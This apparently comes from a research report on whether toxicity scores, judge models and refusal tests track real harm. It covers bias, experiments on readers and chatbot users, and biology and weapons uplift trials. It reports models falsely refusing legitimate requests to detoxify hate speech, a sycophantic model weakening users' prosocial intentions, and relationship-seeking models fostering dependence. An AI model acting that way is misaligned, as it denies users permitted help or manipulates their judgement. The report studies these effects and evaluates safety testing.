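The same study has some data on whether automatic toxicity scores and human ratings fall in proportion. For prompts from tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English, the strictest training filter cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 by 76%, from 0.59 to 0.14. The average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 60%, from 0.10 to 0.04. For prompts in African-American English, the automatic measure fell by 69% and the human rating by 82%, from 0.11 to 0.02. But the human ratings come from only 100 texts per setting and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so although they suggest a real improvement, they can't show whether it was proportional.

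### What strong filtering leaves behind

Average scores can fall together even while the score becomes worse at picking out individual toxic texts. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings:

| Version of the model | Chance of a toxic text in 25, non-toxic prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.49 |
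| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| PPLM only | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| All three methods | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Not every method lowered the correlation, and PPLM raised it. The version with all three methods produced only three rated texts that scored above 0.75, so its correlation of 0.49 is little evidence about high scores. Among texts above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the filtering got stronger. After strong filtering, most of these texts were false positives.

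Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 200 are openly abusive and 100 contain a veiled insult. The classifier flags 90% of the open abuse, none of the veiled insults, and 50 harmless texts, mostly because they mention a minority. A filter removes nearly all the open abuse, and the developer then trains the model to avoid mentioning minorities.

| | Original | After the filter | After the second step |
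|---|---|---|---|
| Openly abusive texts | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Texts with a veiled insult | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged texts that are abusive | 180 | 9 | 9 |
| Flagged texts that are harmless | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| All flagged texts | 230 | 59 | 19 |
| Texts that readers find toxic | 300 | 110 | 110 |

The filter reduces the number of texts that readers find toxic by 63%, less than the 74% fall in flagged texts. The share of false positives among flagged texts rises from 22% to 85%. The second step reduces the number of flagged texts by another 68% but doesn't reduce the number that readers find toxic.

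Something similar seems to have happened in Welbl and colleagues' model. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's texts that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such texts from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The researchers concluded that lowering the scores further might not make people find the texts less toxic.

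### Dialects and identities

A model can also get a lower toxicity score by becoming worse at writing about or for certain people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means that the model predicts a text less well. With PPLM, one of the four methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

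The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of another detoxification method, GeDi, and at the strongest setting perplexity was almost 400 times as high for African-American English.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the treated models with GPT-2's own. The workers found the continuations less toxic under all four methods. But when the prompt was in African-American English, every treated model was more likely to go off topic. A user who writes in that dialect might have to switch dialects to get a useful answer, which Xu and colleagues count as a harm in itself.

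They trace the problem to the labels. Raters who don't know the dialect misjudge it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention the minorities they attack, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A developer who uses the classifier's scores to train a model passes these associations on to it. If the developer then evaluates the model with the same classifier, or one with similar labels, the damage appears as a better toxicity score.

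Human ratings can reveal errors in automatic toxicity scores. In Welbl and colleagues' test with tweets, the automatic score after filtering was still higher for African-American English (0.22) than for White-aligned English (0.14), but the human ratings (0.02 and 0.04, respectively) were too close to tell apart.

These experiments used small models from before 2022, and the size of the effect could be different today. But the cause remains. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data, including work at Google and DeepMind.

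### When the classifier changes

A toxicity score can fall without any change in the text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published 2020 data to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime and had warned users that it couldn't announce every update.

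Researchers who tested a new method often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers, so the new method had the advantage of being scored by a more lenient classifier. A method called UDDIA had an average worst-of-25 score of 33.2% when it was published in late 2022. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%. Subtracting a fixed amount from old scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the classifier's updates didn't affect all methods equally. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse compared with the other methods, while further training on non-toxic text looked better.

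Pozzobon and colleagues also found changes in rankings when they rescored the texts of 37 models on HELM, Stanford's general leaderboard for language models, which was then only about six months old. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone who only wanted a model with low toxicity would have chosen much the same ones.

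A claim that models have become less toxic since 2020 is therefore credible only if the same version of the same classifier scored both the old and new texts. Nobody will be able to do this with Perspective after December 31. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million existing texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers check old results and test new classifiers but can't be used to score a model released in 2027.

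### Judge models

Current judge models come closer than older classifiers to human toxicity ratings of sentences written by language models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had Grok 4.1 write sentences with varying levels of toxicity, and 15 people rated each from 1 to 7. They then compared the average human ratings of 521 sentences with ratings from ten judge models, using several prompts and rating scales. The judges' average rating differed from the human average by 0.16 points. The older classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, averaged 0.82 and 1.03 points below the human average.

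That comparison puts the classifiers at a slight disadvantage, because they estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled this probability to match ratings of how toxic people find it. The judges also did worse on single sentences, where most combinations of model, prompt and scale were off by more than half a point on average. Changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points, so a developer who changed the scale between tests of two chatbot versions could report a large improvement even if the newer version was no less toxic.

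Other recent results are more modest. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, the correlation with human toxicity ratings was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for a small Gemma model. *Optimus* (2025) tested Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service as yes-or-no classifiers and found average F1 scores of 70% and 74.5%.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used 1.25 million news comments labelled by crowd raters and found that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they repeatedly used the word "you". It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

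This error reversed a finding. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often than comments at the top. The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. When Yue and Vance rewrote the comments in the third person, two-thirds of the false increase disappeared.

Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot conversations, so this error may not affect chatbot tests. But any feature that makes a judge err could distort a comparison in the same way if it becomes more common from one version of a chatbot to the next.

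#### Why high agreement can mislead

The usual check, agreement with human labels, may not detect such errors. When toxic texts are rare, raw agreement is high for almost any judge. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a sample of Yue and Vance's comments, crowd raters called 7.5% toxic. Haiku rated the same comments from 0 to 100, and Yue and Vance flagged the 7.5% with the highest ratings. The kappa between these flags and the crowd's labels was 0.31, which corresponds to agreement on about 90% of comments. Two labellers who each flagged 7.5% at random would agree on about 86%, and a judge that called every comment harmless would agree with the crowd on 92.5% but have a kappa of zero. The crowd called only about 36% of the flagged comments toxic. Some of the disagreement is noise in the crowd's labels, since most comments had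 just four raters.

Yue and Vance proved that even a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on their data could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. They recommend having people label a well-chosen sample and using those labels to correct the judge's result. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false increase.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns against relying on raw agreement. It found that judge models were reasonably consistent with themselves but differed substantially from one another across languages.

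Agreement between judges wouldn't prove their scores correct. In the stereotype study *StereoTales* (2026), people and language models rated how harmful 1,580 associations were, and the models typically agreed with one another more than the people did. If models share a mistake, adding a second one as a judge will make that mistake look more certain.

Judge models can do well when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge model decided whether chatbot answers broke particular rules about undesirable behaviour. The model agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

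### Veiled insults and other languages

Classifiers are worst at detecting contempt that is expressed without rude words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reviews a test in which the guard models ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified hateful metaphors as harmless. In another study, researchers trained a language model to write varied insults that standard classifiers missed.

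Methods that reduce open abuse can also reduce veiled insults. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that limits the influence of toxic training text on a model. According to a classifier built to detect implicit toxicity, the method cut the chance of at least one implicitly toxic text from 0.56 to 0.23, while banning bad words cut it only to 0.46. These results still depend on a classifier, but they suggest that how a developer lowers a toxicity score matters as much as how far it falls.

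Toxicity scores in different languages are hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. German texts, by contrast, scored higher than comparable texts in other languages. If a chatbot gained many Hindi-speaking users, its average toxicity score could fall even though its users received as many insults as before.

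### Requests to rewrite hate speech

Toxic words in a request can also make a model refuse somebody who is trying to reduce toxicity. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models by asking them to detoxify hateful or offensive texts while preserving the meaning, as a moderator or a website might. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the English requests, depending on the model and the dataset. A judge model identified the refusals, which included answers that rewrote the text but added a moral lecture.

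The model refused texts about some target groups more often than others. Im and colleagues divided each group's share of the refusals by its share of all the texts and got 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. If insults about nationality made up 10% of the texts, they would account for about 16% of the refusals. Translating the texts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them in Chinese and translating them back reduced refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%, although the hateful content was the same.

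The models are fairly old (including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini), so current refusal rates may be lower. Some of the refusals also may not have been mistakes. If a text demands that an ethnic group leave the country, a polite version that preserves the meaning still demands it, but will probably get a much lower toxicity score. A refusal also gets a low score, but leaves the moderator with the original text.

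### Offence and harm

Where toxicity scores and human raters agree, a lower score is fair evidence that fewer people would call a model's texts offensive, though how many fewer depends on who is reading. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, people's ratings varied with their own experience of harassment, whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target, and their views on filtering online discussion. Even people who agreed that a comment was toxic disagreed about whether it was a threat or an insult, a difference that matters to the person who receives it.

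Raters' judgements of toxicity also miss harms such as wrong medical advice, and some toxic texts probably hurt nobody, such as a villain's insults in a story the user asked for. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time on those feeds, which casts doubt on the assumption that toxicity drives people away.

Welbl and colleagues asked their raters how the work affected them. Although no more than 30% of the texts had a toxicity score above 0.5, 62% of the raters said at least once that the task was worse for their well-being than similar work without toxic language. The question was about the task as a whole, so we can't tell from the answers whether texts with half the score troubled raters half as much.

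## Experiments on people who read or talk with a machine

People who see a lot of toxic text differ in other ways from people who see little. They may follow angrier accounts or have felt worse to begin with, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of the text. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees less of it, so the groups start out alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the change in what they saw. Audits of tests and scores can't provide this evidence because they don't track what happens to readers.

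Researchers have varied toxicity most directly on social media, where they can hide posts from some users but not others. The main experiments with chatbots varied other things, such as how warm the model's replies were.

### Hiding toxic posts

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began, without notice, to hide posts and comments that the classifier Detoxify scored above 0.3 for toxicity from people in the treatment group. Over the next six weeks, the text that the treatment group saw scored 73% lower on average than the control group's, although the extension hid only 7% of posts and comments.

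The treated users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This probably spared other people some abuse, but the decline was much smaller than the 73% drop in the toxic content they read. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which describes another large experiment, reports a similar gap. Users saw and shared fewer toxic posts, but sharing fell by less than viewing. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical user who sees two toxic posts instead of five and shares one instead of two, so that views fall by 60% and shares by 50%.

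Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, reduced how much offensive content users saw without significantly changing how often they visited, how much they read or how many offensive posts they wrote. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, analysed 100,000 users in each trial. The first trial reduced views of offensive comments by 12% over 30 days. The second hid posts and comments with a Perspective score of 0.70 or more, which cut views of offensive posts by 95% over 60 days.

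One likely reason is that people saw so few offensive posts to begin with. In the second trial's control group, only about one in 1,700 post views was of an offensive post, so the 95% cut changed roughly 0.05% of the posts people saw.

These results are about behaviour, which can be a poor guide to how people feel. In the 2025 experiment, treated users spent 9% less time on Facebook and 22% more on related sites where the extension hid nothing. People also click on things they dislike, so this may not mean that they liked Facebook less without the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but no sign of this for a post that only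 contained swearing. Hate and swearing can both raise a toxicity score, so a lower score could mean a real benefit to readers or almost none.

### Anxiety and depression

A later experiment measured mental health directly, and hiding toxic posts made it worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It hid posts and comments with a Perspective score above 0.33, which cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. Participants completed two standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression symptoms before and after.

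Compared with the control group, the treated users' symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). That is about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 points on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people above the cut-off for moderate symptoms on at least one scale rose by 12.1 percentage points.

This is direct evidence that lower toxicity scores don't always mean less harm to readers. As in the heart-rhythm trial, the treatment improved the proxy almost as much as possible, but the outcome got worse. For some of the control group, the extension hid posts at random at a similar rate. This had no effect on symptoms, so the disruption to people's feeds doesn't explain the result. Symptoms were still higher twelve weeks after the start.

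Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the cause is lost social contact. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect on symptoms was close to zero among people who mostly used Reddit, where feeds depend less on personal ties. Hiding a friend's rude post also keeps you from learning what your friends are arguing about.

The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though people dropped out at similar rates in the treatment and control groups. The 12-point rise is also surprisingly large. If everyone's symptoms had risen by the same 0.15 standard deviations, and scores followed a bell curve, only about 5% of people would have crossed the cut-off. Either some people reacted much more strongly than others, or part of the rise is due to chance. The experiment also compared only the normal amount of toxicity with almost none, so it can't show what would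 happen if a platform halved the amount.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, tested five new ways of ranking posts on 9,386 people over six months and found no effect on well-being. The new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, and people reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms. But only one of the five rankings moved toxic posts down the feed, and the main analysis pools all five, so the experiment isn't a close test of the same question.

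### More and less political hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment on X before the US election. The experiment raised some people's exposure to certain political posts and lowered other people's, which helps show how effects vary with exposure. It lasted ten days, and feeds were unchanged for the first three. A language model identified the posts, which expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Such posts need not be rude, so the experiment is only indirectly about toxicity scores.

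The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. All scales in the table run from 0 to 100, and each result is the difference from that experiment's control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
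| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Less exposure improved all three outcomes and more exposure worsened them, which fits a monotonic relation. But the effects on anger and sadness were brief. When participants reported their emotions over the whole week, there was no significant difference.

The effects don't look proportional to the size of the changes. If they were, the 23% increase would have cooled people's feelings by about half a degree, about a quarter as much as the 91% cut warmed them. The estimate is 2.5 degrees, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 4.8, so half a degree is still possible. The treatments also used different posts, since the cut pushed down hostile posts that the user would have seen anyway, while the increase inserted posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's politics.

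The effects on anger were probably nearly equal because of when Piccardi and colleagues asked about it. The question appeared in the feed just after an inserted post, or just where a hostile post would have been. In both experiments, the answers therefore mostly reflected the immediate effect of a hostile post rather than that of the total dose.

### From feeds to chatbots

These findings don't carry over directly to chatbots. Hiding a friend's rude post can make someone lonelier because it removes contact with the friend. When a developer trains a chatbot not to insult people, the user gets a different answer but doesn't lose contact with anyone. The mental health experiment is therefore not evidence that polite chatbots make people depressed.

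The benefits may not carry over to chatbots either. A feed in which 8% of items are toxic leaves much more room for improvement than a chatbot that insults a user once in a thousand answers. Political hostility is perhaps the closest match, because a chatbot could write the same kind of post that cooled the feelings of people using X. But a user normally has to ask for such text, and may react to it differently from somebody who scrolls past it in a feed.

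### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Most chatbot users face greater risks than insults. In the largest conversation experiments, people chatted about gratitude, history or their problems, and most of what the models wrote would pass both a toxicity test and a refusal test. If such conversations harm people, toxicity scores and refusal rates will not show it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or free). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

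The differences between groups were small. At equal daily use, people who used a voice chatbot ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used a text chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who had personal conversations were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

Classifiers for supportive behaviour detected empathy in 47% of the text chatbot's messages and 29% of the neutral voice's. They detected the chatbot ignoring the user's boundaries in 3% of text messages and 14% of the expressive voice's messages. Text scored better on both measures, yet text users did slightly worse on loneliness and dependence. This is weak evidence against replacing toxicity scores with scores for supportive behaviour, because voice users talked for longer, and comparing people at equal minutes can undo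 some of the balance that random assignment creates.

In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day were lonelier, spent less time with others and were more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more, so the study doesn't show whether halving someone's daily use would help them.

The study also had no group without a chatbot, so a slight fall in average loneliness over the month could have come from the season or the holidays. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is better designed to rule out such causes because it randomly assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games. They did this for 21 days, with a follow-up four weeks later.

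### A curve that bends

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. A multiplier, λ, sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at +1 it seeks a relationship most strongly.

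In one study, 2,028 British adults were each assigned to one of five strengths and talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

People found the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) more engaging than the cold ones, by 7 points out of 100. They were also sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by 6 points. But engagement, attachment and the wish for more companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5, and people found the strongest version off-putting.

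An invented curve with the same peak shows what this does to halving. Suppose attachment is 40 + 20λ − 20λ² for λ between 0 and 1:

| λ | Attachment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 43.75 |
| 0 | 40 |

Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 increases attachment by 5 points, but halving it again to 0.25 reduces attachment by only 1.25 points. A developer who tested only the first change would conclude that toning a model down makes people more attached to it, and one who tested only the second would conclude the opposite.

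Like Celsius, λ has a zero that doesn't mean "none". But if attachment rises and then falls as the dose increases, it will do so on any scale that keeps the doses in the same order, including one with a true zero. So relationship-seeking has no monotonic relation to attachment over the whole range, and the two can't be proportional.

The relation can still be useful over part of the range. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at λ = 0.28, which is below the peak. At that level, attachment would probably rise or fall with small changes in the model's warmth.

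#### Attachment and health

Attachment is only a proxy for harm, because people also grow attached to things that are good for them. Kirk and colleagues therefore used standard questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. After four weeks, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but small average effects over that period. There was no clear difference in social health either. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

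An average can hide a minority who are doing badly. For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while enjoyment of them declined, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also emotional, the estimate was one more for every 11. The pattern is based on trends in participants' ratings and isn't a clinical diagnosis.

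Trials this size, like A/B tests, cannot reliably detect rare and severe harm. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm during the study and a safer model halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lack of an effect on average well-being among 2,000 adults from the general population is weak evidence about a few users in crisis.

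Four weeks may also be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and companions, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But it did not assign anyone to use the service, so people who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have kept using it. Also, only 439 of the 1,182 people who took the first survey completed the second.

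A model that simply agrees with users can also influence them without breaking any rule that a refusal test checks. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a model and exchanged eight messages with it. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and they found that this version weakened people's intentions to act for the good of others. The study measured these intentions after a single conversation, and people may behave differently when they next meet the person they argued with.

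### What a refusal does to the person who gets it

Refusals can harm the people who get them, but there is much less evidence on how they affect people in distress or people who need medical information than there is on toxic posts. Most of the evidence on refusals consists of ratings.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial compliance, which resembles OpenAI's safe completions, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's motive made almost no difference. Models rarely used partial compliance and reward models undervalued it, so training with those reward models could favour worse answers.

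Halving negative perceptions doesn't necessarily halve harm. A refusal may only briefly annoy a study participant, but it may lead someone who urgently needs the answer to take the wrong dose. The ratings can still help a developer choose between two responses that are equally safe for everyone other than the user.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can hurt a distressed user. Someone confiding in a chatbot suddenly gets a scripted message, feels rejected and has nobody else to talk to, which could raise the risk of physical harm. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, and the paper supports it with users' descriptions of their experiences.

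*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a small study with more mixed results, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 people. On average, participants rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). A refusal might hurt at first but later lead someone to a therapist. However, only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, and the study did not measure their wellbeing before and after it.

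#### Whether people follow a referral

Many refusals in a crisis include a helpline number, and their value depends largely on whether people use it. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people a month complete the site's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts, and 70% of them score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The study was a randomised trial of a short intervention to encourage more of them to make contact.

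If chatbot users behaved the same way, at least nine in ten referrals would not even get someone to the contact page, but a refusal test would still give the chatbot a full score for them. The true share of such referrals could be higher or lower, because people on a helpline's own website have already gone looking for help.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts how many times, up to ten, a user with suicidal thoughts can decline outside help before the chatbot stops recommending it. It also records whether the chatbot asks what is keeping the user from seeking help. This test is closer to a real crisis than a single blunt prompt, but it still measures the chatbot's behaviour, and a tenth recommendation could persuade one person to call for help but make another leave the conversation.

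Some evidence on medical questions concerns disclaimers, which are milder than refusals. *But it sounded confident* found that adding a disclaimer to a chatbot's answer was only modestly and inconsistently linked to people's stated willingness to get a second opinion. In a scenario about a rash, the disclaimer didn't increase willingness at all. The study didn't measure whether anyone saw a doctor, or what happens to patients when a chatbot refuses to answer.

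None of these studies randomly gave distressed or ill people a refusal and then measured their health. It would be unethical to give someone at risk of suicide a curt refusal as an experiment, but less dangerous problems are easier to study. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) randomly assigned people who had been through a breakup to one chatbot session or to questionnaires only, and measured their distress seven days later. The study, which aimed to recruit only 220 people, found a sustained reduction in distress after the session.

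Researchers could use a similar design to compare a flat refusal with a partial answer on a topic such as sleep or heartbreak. For users in crisis, they could compare two careful responses that both include a helpline, and count how many people contact it. If 10% of people contacted it after one response and 15% after the other, a trial with about 700 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

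## Experiments on whether a model's help lets people do harm

Refusing a request protects other people only if the answer would have helped someone harm them. For that to happen, the answer must be correct, and the user must understand it, be able to carry it out, and act on it.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people with bad intentions answers that violate its safety policy. On a refusal test, all 1,000 answers count as equal failures. But suppose only 500 of the answers are correct, 250 people understand them, 25 of those have the skill to use them, and 5 carry out attacks. If four of the five would have managed with a search engine, the model has added one attack.

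Uplift trials measure how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm, which is part of what refusal tests miss. Researchers give one group a model and ordinary tools, give another group only the ordinary tools, and compare what the two groups can do. Anthropic uses the internet as the comparison in its own trials because it is the most easily accessible alternative. The trials measure only ability because researchers can't let participants carry out an attack. Evidence about that last step has to come from records of real attacks.

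### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

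The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence but involved no dangerous pathogen. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
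| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The first row comes from only four people with models and five without, too few to rule out that models more than doubled the completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

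Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

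The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters developers use to block dangerous requests and answers, so the trial shows what the models could contribute without that protection. Blocking this help would probably have prevented few completions, if any, by novices using mid-2025 models.

### Written and computer-based tasks

Studies find much larger gains from models when people only have to write or compute an answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several models from 2025. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and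 accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. The groups were not fully random because ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 who did the coding tasks.

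A trial can also find expert-level text but little uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with a little relevant education plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a model from the start, another worked without one, and a third planned without one and then used a model to revise the plan. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

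By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared in all four areas, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A judge model that read only the answers could have counted serious failures in every area.

Earlier trials gave mixed results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) review them in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* using an uplift ratio, which is the performance of people with a model divided by that of people without one. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. The table shows the trials for which they could give a ratio, including one by the research organisation RAND.

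| Trial | Written task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, models from 2023 | Attack planning | 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Biological research questions | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Planning to acquire a weapon | 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Planning to acquire a weapon | 2.5, significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Virology | 1.97, significance not given |

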